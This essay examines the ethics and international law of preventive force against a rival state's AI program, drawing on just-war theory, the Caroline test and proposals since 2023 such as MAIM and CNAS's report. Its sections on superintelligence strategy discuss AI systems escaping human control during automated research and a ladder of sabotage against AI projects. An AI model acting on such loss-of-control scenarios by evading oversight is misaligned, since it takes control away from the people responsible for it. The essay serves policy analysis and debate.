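# The Ethics of Preventive Force Against Another State's Dangerous AI Program

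## Preventive force, sovereignty and the tests of a just war

Preventive force is force a state uses against a threat that may arise later, when no attack is under way or imminent. European monarchies fought preventive wars to keep rivals from growing too strong, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely over weapons its government feared Iraq had or would soon be able to make. Since 2023 several writers have proposed that a government sabotage, or as a last resort bomb, another country's AI program before it produces a system that could dominate or destroy other states. These writers usually have in mind a superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks.

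An AI program is an unusual target for a war of self-defense because it involves no troops massing at a border. It consists mostly of researchers, computer chips and electricity. It may belong to a private company, and much of its work may be ordinary. Whether a state could rightly attack it depends on distinctions that philosophers and lawyers drew long before AI became a concern.

### Preemption and prevention

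Preemptive force is force against an attack that is about to begin. If a man in a bar sees another man draw back his fist and hits him first, most people would call that self-defense. Suppose instead that he had gone to the other man's house a month earlier and broken his arm, because the two were on bad terms and the other had taken up boxing. That is prevention, and most people would call it assault, even if a fight was coming.

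In *Just and Unjust Wars*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1977) placed anticipatory attacks between states on a spectrum. At one end, a state reacts almost by reflex to an imminent attack, and the Caroline test, a nineteenth-century diplomatic formula, allows little more than this. At the other end, a state responds to a distant danger and can choose whether to fight. Iraq belonged at the distant end. When the Bush administration talked of preemption in 2002, Walzer objected to the word because nobody expected an Iraqi attack "tomorrow or next Tuesday, so there is nothing to preempt" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Debating Preemptive War*). A contributor to the roundtable *Evaluating the Preemptive Use of Force* (2003) observed that the president seemed ready to treat a potential enemy's mere possession of weapons of mass destruction as grounds for war, although writers on war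 had historically considered preventive war illegitimate.

Clear cases of preemption are harder to find. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt on June 5, 1967. In the preceding three weeks, Egypt had built up its army in the Sinai, expelled the UN force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Nasser had announced that if war came, Egypt would aim to destroy Israel. Yet Walzer doubted that Egypt meant to start a war. He defended the Israeli strike anyway, partly because Israel relied on reservists who could not stay mobilized for long, while Egypt's regular troops could remain on the border indefinitely. His test is therefore looser than strict preemption. He requires a "sufficient threat": a manifest intent to injure, enough active preparation to make that intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly raises the risk. Ordinary arms-race preparations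 do not meet this test unless they breach some agreed limit.

The motives also differ. Levy writes that preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, whereas preventers want one now because they expect to fight on worse terms later. His example of prevention is Germany in 1914, whose leaders wanted to block the rise of Russia.

That kind of calculation draws on an old argument about the balance of power. In 1700 Spain offered its throne to a grandson of Louis XIV, and Britain and its allies went to war to stop France and Spain from becoming one great power. As Walzer reconstructs their reasoning, the balance of power protects the liberty of Europe and so is worth some fighting, and fighting before the balance tips brings smaller losses than fighting afterwards. The case for striking a rival's AI program before it confers a decisive advantage rests on the same reasoning.

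Walzer found plausible the reply that power shifts all the time, so states that accepted the argument for preventive war would keep finding reasons to fight. But he based his own objection on the fact that the soldiers a preventive attacker kills have not yet threatened anyone. They were going about legitimate business, and the hostility that supposedly justifies killing them is still imaginary. This objection is stronger when the dead are engineers and technicians. Walzer's tests also require an enemy who means harm, so they do not cover the danger that a rival's engineers, wishing nobody ill, will build a system they cannot control.

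Dipert (2021) argues that some preventive wars are moral, and that most of the intuition against them comes from doubt about what the attacker can know. His definition requires the attacker to reasonably believe that the other nation *will* attack, at some indefinite or non-immediate time. A government that fears what a rival could do with a powerful AI system but has no settled view of what the rival will do does not meet this requirement.

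### Six conditions for going to war

Just-war theory, a tradition that began in religion and is now mostly secular, falls between pacifism and the view that morality has no place in war. Seth Lazar's *War*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists the six conditions that the tradition usually sets for resorting to war. Each can be applied to preventive force against another state's AI program.

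| Condition | What it requires | What it asks of an attack on an AI program |
|---|---|---|
| Just cause | The war aims to avert the right kind of injury, traditionally aggression or mass atrocity. | The program must threaten an injury of that order, and not just the loss of a lead in technology or trade. |
| Legitimate authority | Whoever wages the war has the authority to do so. | Whoever orders the attack must have the right to act for the people whom it exposes to retaliation. |
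| Right intention | The attacker pursues the just cause and does not use it as an excuse. | The attacker must want to remove the danger, and not to protect its own AI industry from a competitor. |
| Last resort (necessity) | No less harmful way exists to achieve the just cause. | Negotiation, inspection and other milder measures must offer no acceptable way to remove the danger. |
| Prospect of success | The war is likely enough to achieve its aims. | The attack must stand a fair chance of stopping the program, or of delaying it long enough to matter. |
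| Proportionality | The good that the war does outweighs the harm, after moral weighting. | The harm that the attack prevents must outweigh the deaths, the retaliation and the risk of a wider war. |

Lazar warns against using the list as a checklist. He thinks only necessity and proportionality are strictly required, and the other four matter because they affect whether those two are met. Proportionality compares an action with doing nothing, while necessity compares it with every other option that has some prospect of averting or reducing the threat. In his example, an attacker threatens one person's life. Killing her would be proportionate, but if knocking her out would stop her, killing her is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

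Both comparisons are made before anyone knows the outcome, so they have to use expected harms, meaning each possible harm weighted by its probability. In an invented example, an air strike has a 60 percent chance of stopping a dangerous program and would kill 500 people, while a treaty with inspections has a 50 percent chance and would kill nobody. The strike is a last resort only if the extra ten percentage points are worth 500 lives. They clearly are not if the feared outcome is a lost export market. If it is the death of eight billion people, ten points amount to 800 million expected lives, which on a simple count far outweigh the 500. With stakes that large, the two conditions by themselves restrain very little, and the judgment depends almost entirely on whether anyone should believe the probabilities. Few moral philosophers would accept the simple count, however, because they give more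 weight, for instance, to harm that an agent intends than to harm the agent merely foresees.

There is reason to distrust such estimates. Renic (2026) observes in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that belligerents have always tended to overestimate their chances of victory and underestimate the losses. He adds that "success" has no fixed meaning. NATO's military victory in Libya in 2011 was never in doubt, but the country then fell apart politically. Similarly, an attack on an AI program could destroy the facility, only for the same people to continue the work elsewhere with less caution.

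The six conditions were developed for full-scale war, and much of what people propose against AI programs is more limited. In a 2006 preface, Walzer argued that his objections to preventive war do not apply to preventive force short of war, such as the embargo and no-fly zones around Iraq in the 1990s, because these lack war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He permitted such force only against brutal regimes with a record of aggression or massacre, which would exclude many states that might build advanced AI. Writers on limited force have since added a condition that Renic describes as the probability of escalation. Under this condition, a limited strike is hard to defend if it is likely to grow into open war.

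### Use of force and armed attack

International law is stricter about preventive force than most of the philosophers are. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids every member the "threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence. The main exception, Article 51, preserves the "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately.

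The UN Charter defines neither "use of force" nor "armed attack", but most lawyers reserve "armed attack" for more serious uses of force, such as an invasion or a bombing raid rather than a few shots across a border. On that reading, a state can suffer an illegal use of force without gaining a right to respond with force.

Training an AI system is not a use of force in any ordinary sense, let alone an armed attack, but bombing the building where it happens is certainly a use of force and very probably an armed attack. On a plain reading, then, the state that strikes first breaks Article 2(4), and its target acquires the right of self-defense. To avoid this conclusion, the attacker would have to argue that Article 51 also covers attacks that have not yet occurred. Some lawyers think the "inherent right" extends to an imminent attack. It is much harder to extend it to a threat that may emerge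 in a few years, and Walzer takes it as settled that international law does not allow preventive war.

The Charter allows the United Nations to act preventively as a collective body. Under Articles 39 and 42, the Security Council can find a "threat to the peace" and authorize military force against it, even if no armed attack has occurred. The decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any permanent member can veto it. The United States and China, which have the leading AI programs, are both permanent members.

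### Why sovereignty matters morally

Sovereignty is a state's right to govern its own territory free of outside force and coercion. Walzer thought the legal rule protecting it was more than a convenience among governments, and critics still start from his account.

In his view, a state has rights only because its members do, and its rights are the collective form of theirs. Over generations, the people of a country build what he calls a common life through shared experience and many kinds of cooperation. The state protects both this common life and their individual lives. An attack across the border therefore wrongs them because it forces them to choose between their rights and their safety.

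The argument compares states to persons, which Walzer calls the domestic analogy. A tenant does not own his home, but he has a right to keep strangers out because he needs a place where he is safe. A people's claim to its territory likewise rests on its need for a safe place to live, whether or not it has legal title to the land. Walzer applies this to Alsace and Lorraine, which France and Germany both claimed in 1870 on respectable historical grounds. He thinks the loyalty of the inhabitants, most of whom sided with France, should have decided the matter regardless of the old titles. Borders may be arbitrary, but people can live in some security inside them, and once an army crosses them nobody knows where it will stop.

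On Walzer's account, aggression is the international equivalent of robbery or murder. But unlike domestic law, which grades crimes by severity, the theory of aggression uses a single term for every violation of a state's territory or independence, from the seizure of a strip of land to outright conquest, and each violation justifies forceful resistance. A raid on one data center would count as aggression, just as an invasion would. The raiders might see it as surgical, but the country attacked would be entitled to fight back.

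Walzer admits that the analogy is imperfect. States are collections of people, and no police force has authority over them, so he allows a threatened state to strike somewhat sooner than a threatened citizen. The protection is also conditional, since a state's own defense may have no moral justification if the state does not defend any common life.

Critics of that last point, as Lazar recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, asked whether a large modern country has one common life at all, and noted that the government is sometimes the greatest danger to its own citizens. David Rodin raised another problem, using the case of an invading army that would take over without killing anyone so long as nobody resists. If a state's right to defend itself comes from its members' right to physical safety, the state has no right to resist, since resisting would put lives at risk. Most people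 think it may still resist. Some philosophers answer that people have a strong interest in being governed by their own people, even when the government is not a liberal democracy. That interest would still apply in a bloodless attack, and it would give the citizens of an authoritarian state grounds to object if foreigners destroyed a national AI program, even at night when the building was empty.

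### Judging states and judging individuals

Walzer's book is the leading statement of traditional just-war theory, which treats war as something states do to each other. His critics founded the rival revisionist school, which judges war by what individuals may do to other individuals. According to Lazar's *Just War Theory*, traditionalists look for moral foundations for something close to current international law, while revisionists regard that law as a pragmatic fiction at best.

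A traditionalist first asks whether a strike on an AI laboratory responds to one state's aggression against another, and then distinguishes combatants from civilians. The attacker may not target the laboratory's civilian staff, but may accept some civilian deaths as a side effect if the military aim justifies them. The pilots do nothing wrong by flying the mission as long as they follow the rules of combat, and their government is responsible for the decision to attack.

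Revisionists typically hold that a justified war is made up of justified acts of self-defense and defense of others, so the attacker needs a reason to harm each person it harms. Usually the reason is that the person is liable, meaning they have lost the right not to be harmed in a given way through their own conduct, for instance by knowingly contributing to a wrongful threat. A chief scientist might be liable when a conscript guarding the laboratory gate is not, which reverses the traditional view that soldiers are legitimate targets and civilians are not. Revisionists also hold that a pilot who bombs the laboratory without a just cause acts wrongly even if he aims carefully.

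Revisionism gives borders less weight, which may make a strike seem easier to justify. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz has criticized it for that reason. According to Lazar's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kutz fears that it would license the sort of adventure that went wrong in Iraq. But revisionism also makes the killing harder to defend, since most of the people in or near a data center have done very little to threaten anyone.

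The two schools are closer on prevention than their premises suggest. Lazar accepts that force could in principle be a last resort long before an enemy attacks, but he wants international law to keep its restrictions because governments so often overestimate what force will achieve. Most revisionists would also leave the law of war roughly as it is, for practical reasons, though they hold that a person whose conscience conflicts with the law should follow conscience. A revisionist could therefore want the law to forbid every preventive strike on an AI program and still think that a leader ought to order one in some future case.

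## What has been proposed against foreign AI programs since 2023

Writers who have proposed force against foreign AI programs disagree about the danger. Some think a superintelligence would kill everyone, whichever country built it, while others mainly fear that a rival would build one successfully and use it to dominate other countries. Their proposals range from air strikes to a planning exercise, though headlines have tended to describe them all as calls for bombing.

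### A moratorium backed by air strikes

In March 2023, a week after an open letter asked AI companies to pause their largest experiments for six months, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine that a pause was far too little. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had been writing about superintelligence for about twenty years. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he predicted that if anyone built a superintelligence under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die.

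Yudkowsky wanted governments to shut down all large clusters of AI chips, cap the computing power anyone may use to train a system, and lower the cap as training methods improved. Governments and armies would get no exemption, and an international agreement would stop the forbidden work from moving abroad. His essay became notorious for proposing that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI later took this phrase as the starting point for an analysis in *Refining MAIM* (2025). Yudkowsky added that nuclear-armed signatories should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

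This trigger comes very early. The signatories would act when their intelligence services found a cluster under construction, which somebody might later use to make a dangerous system. The country building it might mean no harm, and since it never signed, it need not have broken a promise. However, the attacking states would already have closed their own large clusters, so they could not use the attack to gain a lead in AI.

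Some readers thought Yudkowsky had called for nuclear strikes. He denied this in notes added to the copy of the essay on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and wrote that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first still made sense to him. The nuclear risk he meant was that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike on its data center. He also rejected violence by private individuals and distinguished it from his proposal. Under his proposal, states would announce the rule in advance and apply it to everyone, so any country could avoid an attack by not building the cluster.

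In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, propose a treaty that puts AI chips under international monitoring. They suggest a limit as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, about as many as one server holds. They argue that if a country refuses and builds a large data center, other governments should first explain that they fear for their lives and ask it to stop. If it continues, those governments should be prepared to destroy the data center by cyberattack, sabotage or conventional bombing, even if the country has nuclear weapons. MIRI has since drafted an international agreement along these lines.

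This proposal depends almost entirely on the premise that a superintelligence built anywhere in the near future would kill everyone. Someone who is sure of that will think almost any risk worth taking to prevent it, but someone who puts the chance at 5 percent has to compare it with the chance that the air strike itself starts a nuclear war, and might well support the treaty without air strikes to enforce it.

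### Dominance and loss of control

Two years later, a proposal with more influential backers added a second danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's advanced AI project: the rival might keep control of the AI and dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and at the time Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data.

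"Superintelligence Strategy" describes two degrees of dominance. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could, for instance, wreck another country's infrastructure in a sudden cyberattack, but its rivals' nuclear weapons would still deter the worst attacks. A "strategic monopoly" would remove even that protection, because AI might reveal where every missile submarine was hiding or make it possible to shoot down any missiles a victim launched in reply. The paper suggests that a country with the only superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors did the Aztecs.

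People could lose control of AI gradually, as they hand over more and more decisions, or because someone deliberately releases a dangerous system. The most important case between states is an accident during an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. *Superintelligence Strategy* gives the example of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times, which on a naive count equals the work of a million researchers. Its argument does not depend on so large a gain. Even if the whole process went only ten times faster than today, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that people who started a recursion at full speed with present safeguards would very probably lose control of it.

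Hendrycks and his co-authors also fear that officials in an AI race might tolerate a 10 percent or greater chance of losing control to stay ahead. That is over 30,000 times the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when he put the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

Which of these dangers an attacker fears affects whether evidence of safety would reassure it. Suppose China is building a very powerful system and the United States is deciding whether to sabotage it. If the Americans fear an accident, Chinese engineers could, at least in principle, reassure them by showing that their safeguards work. But if they fear domination, the same demonstration would alarm them more, because they are afraid of an AI that reliably obeys Beijing.

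Domination threatens outsiders and might even benefit the builder's own citizens, but an uncontrolled AI threatens everyone, so an attacker could claim to be protecting those citizens too. That claim would be hard to believe from an American government running a similar project at home with similar safeguards. The risk of an accident would apply equally to the American project, so only the fear of domination could explain why the government attacked one and kept the other. Yudkowsky's moratorium avoids this problem because it binds the attackers too.

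Hendrycks and colleagues write that a rival threatens other states' survival whether it loses control of its AI or keeps control of a sufficiently powerful one. If they are right, no safety measure can by itself make a national superintelligence project acceptable to other countries. The builder would have to stop, or share control of the result in a way the others trusted.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

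*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that this fear will produce a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. During the Cold War, neither nuclear superpower attacked the other, because the other could destroy it in reply. Under MAIM, no state would try for a monopoly on superintelligence, because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project before it was finished.

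Unlike a nuclear power, which threatens to strike back after an attack, a state that practices MAIM threatens to strike before anyone has attacked it. The comparison hides this difference, which matters ethically because carrying out the threat would be a use of preventive force.

"Superintelligence Strategy" leaves the trigger for an attack vague, referring to "destabilizing" projects and to any project that a rival believes poses an unacceptable risk. Under the second wording, a state could be attacked because a rival misread its intentions. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the paper, later gave a more definite example on X, which MIRI quotes, of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expected this process to take months and to be visible from outside. MIRI replied that it might go too fast for anyone to respond, and that waiting until then would leave almost no margin for error.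 It would prefer to deter rivals much earlier, when they manufacture advanced chips or gather them in large data centers, which other states could monitor more easily. But an earlier trigger also puts the attack further from the harm it is meant to prevent, and makes targets of more people whose work is harmless.

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible measures on a ladder:

1. Espionage against AI developers.
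2. Covert sabotage, which slows or spoils a project without revealing that anyone has attacked it.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centers or on the power plants that supply them.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Broader hostilities, such as attacks on many data centers at once or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, since milder sabotage should be enough. The ladder gives the target a chance to back down at each step. MIRI points out that it also suits an attacker who cannot tell whether milder measures will work without trying them. The last step is a different kind of threat, because hitting unrelated targets punishes a rival for having an AI project rather than disabling the project.

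Much of the advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* is about keeping the standoff from turning into a war. The paper says governments should explain the escalation ladder to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a larger conflict. They should build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and pariah states, because deterrence only works on those who weigh consequences. They should also use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services such as chatbots. An AI system might do the inspecting, since it could report whether a facility was breaking the rules without revealing its secrets to a foreign government. The paper also mentions joint off-switches.

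Other parts of the advice would make attacks easier. The paper recommends that states improve their ability to carry out cyberattacks, partly so that they never need missiles, and that they agree not to fortify their data centers. It bases the second idea on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. This is a lot to ask of a government, which would have to leave some of its most valuable facilities open to foreign attack and trust its rivals to attack only for good reasons.

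*Superintelligence Strategy* presents MAIM as the default, which will come about without a treaty as soon as states recognize their situation. The paper is less consistent about whether MAIM has already arrived. The abstract says it "already describes the strategic picture", while the executive summary says states are approaching it. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an accompanying op-ed in TIME, says "we may soon enter" such a dynamic.

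The main evidence in *Superintelligence Strategy* is that a rival could sabotage an AI project fairly easily, while moving the project underground would take several extra years, cost several hundred billion dollars, and still leave it open to sabotage from within. The paper also recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. This supports the claim that states could attack and might be tempted to, but it does not establish that fear of an attack is holding anyone back now. In April 2025, MIRI asked why there were no visible threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, apart from export controls. Covert sabotage might go unnoticed, so the lack of visible cases does not settle the matter.

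### The CNAS report

By December 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted military preemption among the positions in the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks (CNAS, 2025). Jacob Stokes, deputy director of its Indo-Pacific program and a former Obama administration national security official, discussed the subject at length in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published on August 27.

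Stokes assumes, without predicting, that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how the United States and China would behave. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a policy of stopping a rival's AGI would begin sooner than one of stopping its superintelligence. But two of his points weaken the case for an urgent attack. He is less certain than Hendrycks and his co-authors that the winner of an AI race would dominate. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. He also finds that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide AI work in China as it does in Silicon Valley.

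In one of his nine recommendations, he asks policymakers to rehearse "when and how the United States might intervene" against a Chinese attempt to build AGI. The wording omits whether it should intervene at all, although participants in an exercise could conclude that it should not. He also wants the government to open diplomatic channels with China about AI and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

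The summary on CNAS's website does not mention bombing. The harsher passages come from press quotations of the full report. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes describes sabotaging "the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls physical attack, the final option, the most dangerous. The Bulgarian news site Dir.bg reports his reasoning that states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal practice short of war, while bombing would cross a line that the United States and China have never crossed.

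It is again unclear what would trigger a strike. In TechRadar's quotation, Stokes describes a state that already leads in AGI, and "the leading state" could be either country. But a September 2026 commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, which cites a South China Morning Post article as its basis, reports that he also raised preventive strikes before China reaches AGI. The commentary also quotes William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight in Washington, who thought it extremely reckless to strike data centers for what they might or might not do in the future and warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

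Data centers have already been attacked for other reasons. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Unlike the Iranians, who cited what the computers were allegedly already doing, an attacker trying to prevent AGI would have to cite what they might produce later.

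### Predicting, preparing and recommending

These authors differ more than they appear to in headlines such as TechRadar's, or The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). A person can predict that states will attack each other's AI programs, ask a government to prepare for such an attack, or recommend one. Predicting an attack is compatible with thinking it deplorable, but anyone who recommends one has to show that it would be right.

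| | What they predict | What they want governments to prepare | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, and his book with Soares | Almost certain death for everyone if anyone builds a superintelligence | Monitoring of AI chips and a rule that everyone knows in advance | Destroying a data center if a country defies the moratorium and will not stop |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Rivals will disable AI projects that they find too threatening | Better means of cyberattack, a known ladder of measures, inspections | A credible threat of sabotage, but no particular attack |
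| Stokes, for CNAS | Greater risk of conflict as AGI approaches | An exercise on when and how to intervene against China | No immediate attack; in the press quotations, bombing is the last and most dangerous option |

Hendrycks and his co-authors have to recommend threats as well as predict them. Deterrence works only if each side believes the threat, so anyone who relies on MAIM to keep the peace has to want governments to threaten convincingly. The TIME op-ed openly argues that the United States "must make clear" that rival projects aimed at superintelligence will provoke retaliation, and that it should expand its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of foreign AI programs. Whether a government may threaten what it would be wrong to do is a separate moral question.

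Stokes asks for less. At an online event a week after the report appeared, he wanted the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to examine scenarios for disrupting Chinese efforts, according to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*. He also thought Washington should work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures. Officials who settle in advance what would count as good evidence may find it harder to act on bad evidence in a crisis. But an agency with a plan and a list of targets could also start looking for reasons to use them.

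### The Chinese reply

In a commentary on the CNAS report, Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that Kurt Campbell, later a senior White House official, had helped to found CNAS, and warned that the ideas could become official policy as people moved between think tanks and government. It also warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country could label another's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat.

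That last warning is a serious argument, similar to the old objection that states which accept preventive war will keep finding reasons to fight. The accusation about official policy is weaker. The commentary on 华侨网 condemned the report just as firmly, but noted that a think tank's report is not a decision of the American government.

Neither government appears to have responded officially to the report by mid-September 2026. China's Foreign Ministry did respond to a much milder proposal by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, whose essay called for a global slowdown in AI development and continued limits on sales of advanced chips to China. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a ministry spokesman answered on September 14 that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the governance of AI. Global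 Times called Amodei's essay a Cold War playbook. In its commentary on CNAS, it had described talk of military strikes as a further stage of the same effort to contain China's technology.

Anyone who relies on a ladder of measures assumes that each side can tell a mild step from a grave one and will respond in proportion. But if Beijing regards export controls, sabotage and bombing as parts of a single campaign, it may respond to a step that Washington considers mild much more strongly than Washington expects.

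The argument from dominance also gives China a reason to attack first. According to the research organization Epoch AI, as cited by 华侨网, American models are several months ahead of Chinese ones, so for now China has more reason to fear a rival's monopoly. Hendrycks and his co-authors accept this. They oppose an American crash program to build superintelligence partly because satellites would easily spot the site, and they do not expect China to wait for the program to succeed.

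## Imminence: the Caroline test and whether AI development can meet it

If China attacked an American superintelligence project before the project succeeded, China would have to explain why it could not wait. Governments that strike first usually claim that the other side's attack was imminent, meaning so close that waiting would have removed the chance to defend themselves. The idea goes back at least to Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, who held that the danger must be immediate. But most lawyers start with the Caroline, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837, and a letter about its destruction.

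### The raid on the Caroline

In 1837 Britain was fighting a rebellion in its Canadian colonies. A rebel force made up mostly of Americans held Navy Island, on the British side of the Niagara River, and hired an American steamer, the *Caroline*, to bring it men and munitions. *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense* (Waxman, 2018) describes how Canadian militia under British authority crossed the river on the night of December 29 to the American shore, where the ship was docked. They set it on fire and sent it toward Niagara Falls. Amos Durfee, an American, died in the raid.

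According to Green's *Docking the Caroline*, the diplomacy that followed was slow and rather muted. The United States demanded redress, and the British minister in Washington pleaded self-defense and self-preservation. The American minister in London wrote that British forces had been in no imminent danger, and the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, took more than three years to answer him. Meanwhile, New York had arrested a Canadian, Alexander McLeod, for his alleged part in the raid. Britain replied that the raid was an official act, for which no individual could be held responsible. This reply revived the dispute over whether the raid was lawful.

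On April 24, 1841, the new American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In July 1842 he repeated the passage to Lord Ashburton, whom Britain had sent to Washington to settle this and other disputes. Ashburton accepted the principle and claimed that the raid on the *Caroline* satisfied it. Webster disagreed, but Ashburton expressed regret that nobody had apologized sooner, and the two men let the matter rest. Their governments never agreed on whether the raid had met the standard, and a historian quoted in *The Merits of the Case* thought it "hardly met the requirements".

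### What Webster asked for

Webster began by placing the burden of proof on Britain, which had to show necessity. The United States applied a looser standard to its own conduct. Opinio Juris' *The Other Carolines* (2020) quotes an American statement that occupying passes beyond the Mexican frontier "needs no justification but the necessity which led to it".

In Webster's Caroline formula, "instant" and "overwhelming" describe the necessity of self-defense, not the enemy's attack. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, points out that the formula never mentions imminence, although lawyers usually trace the imminence requirement to it. The distinction between an urgent need to act and an imminent attack matters because a state might know that an attack is months away and still have to act tonight to prevent it. Much of the later effort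 to loosen the imminence requirement relies on this distinction.

Webster explained "no choice of means" by listing what the raiders might have done instead. They could have warned the people on board, waited for daylight, tried to tell the innocent from the guilty, or seized and held the ship. Britain had to show that each alternative was impracticable or would have failed. For an AI program, the equivalents would include warning the government, demanding inspection, and acting against only part of a facility.

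The phrase about deliberation is the hardest to satisfy. Air strikes take planning, and a government that has planned for weeks has had time to deliberate. Taken literally, this phrase would rule out almost any attack on a data center.

Finally, an early version of proportionality required even a necessary raid to involve "nothing unreasonable or excessive" and to stay within the limits of the necessity that justified it.

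The formula has less authority than its fame might lead readers to expect. Green doubts that it stated the law of its time, since Britain had bombarded Copenhagen in 1807 merely because it feared that Napoleon would use Denmark to attack, and one exchange of letters between two governments could hardly bind others. He still finds it a useful guide to modern law. The Nuremberg tribunal relied on it in rejecting Germany's claim that invading Norway had forestalled an imminent Allied landing.

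The Caroline affair is also an odd precedent for striking first, because nobody involved was defending a right to strike an enemy who had done nothing yet. The English lawyer Robert Phillimore wrote in 1842 that the rebels on Navy Island had been firing on the British frontier day and night. O'Meara therefore thinks the raid may have been a response to an attack already in progress.

### Whether Article 51 allows a state to strike first

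The UN Charter, written a century later, made the question harder because Article 51 recognizes an "inherent right" of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have argued ever since about whether that right includes anticipatory self-defense, the usual name for force used before an armed attack has occurred. Josef Kunz wrote in 1947 that it did not, even if an attack was imminent. Derek Bowett replied in 1958 that the article left the older right intact, including the right to act against an imminent danger.

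Kunz had the plainer reading of the text, but Bowett's side has the better common-sense argument, since it seems absurd to require a government to watch missiles being fueled and wait for them to land. Yoram Dinstein tried to satisfy both sides with "interceptive" self-defense, which lets a state act once its enemy has embarked on an apparently irreversible course. Lubell (2014), in *The Problem of Imminence in an Uncertain World*, shows why this does not quite work. If missiles are in flight and nobody can recall them, the attack is already occurring, whereas troops marching toward a border can still be ordered back, so stopping them is anticipatory.

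In 1986 and again in 2005, the International Court of Justice declined to decide whether a state may use force against an imminent attack, because the parties had not raised the issue. In the 2005 case, between Congo and Uganda, the Court did say that Article 51 does not let a state use force to protect "perceived security interests" beyond its terms. O'Meara finds that most scholars now accept a limited right to act against imminent attacks, and that the United States, Britain, Australia, Iran and Israel assert one. But a large group of states has consistently opposed it, so he considers the law unsettled. He considers the law on preventive force settled, since nearly all scholars and most governments reject it.

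A state that wants to attack a rival's AI program therefore has a strong incentive to describe the threat as imminent. Whether it can do so depends on how broadly "imminent" can be interpreted.

### Attempts to loosen the test

Walzer meant his "sufficient threat" standard (intent to injure, active preparation and greater risk in waiting) to cover Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, even if no Egyptian invasion was coming. According to one account that Lubell cites, most governments accepted Israel's attack because they thought an Arab attack was imminent. Walzer's looser rule therefore gained little legal support from the case that inspired it. Later writers adopted his point about the risk of waiting, often without the other two conditions, although those two provide most of the protection for a state that means no harm.

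The US National Security Strategy of 2002 went much further. The Bush administration argued that legal scholars and jurists had often tied imminence to visible preparations, such as armies and navies mobilizing, whereas terrorists and "rogue states" might use weapons of mass destruction without warning. It claimed the right to act "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". This claim is hard to reconcile with any ordinary sense of imminence. The Non-Aligned Movement, which represents more than half the world's states, rejected the doctrine. Britain also rejected it, a year after joining the invasion of Iraq. O'Meara reads a 2016 US policy report as quietly abandoning the doctrine, since the report again required an imminent attack.

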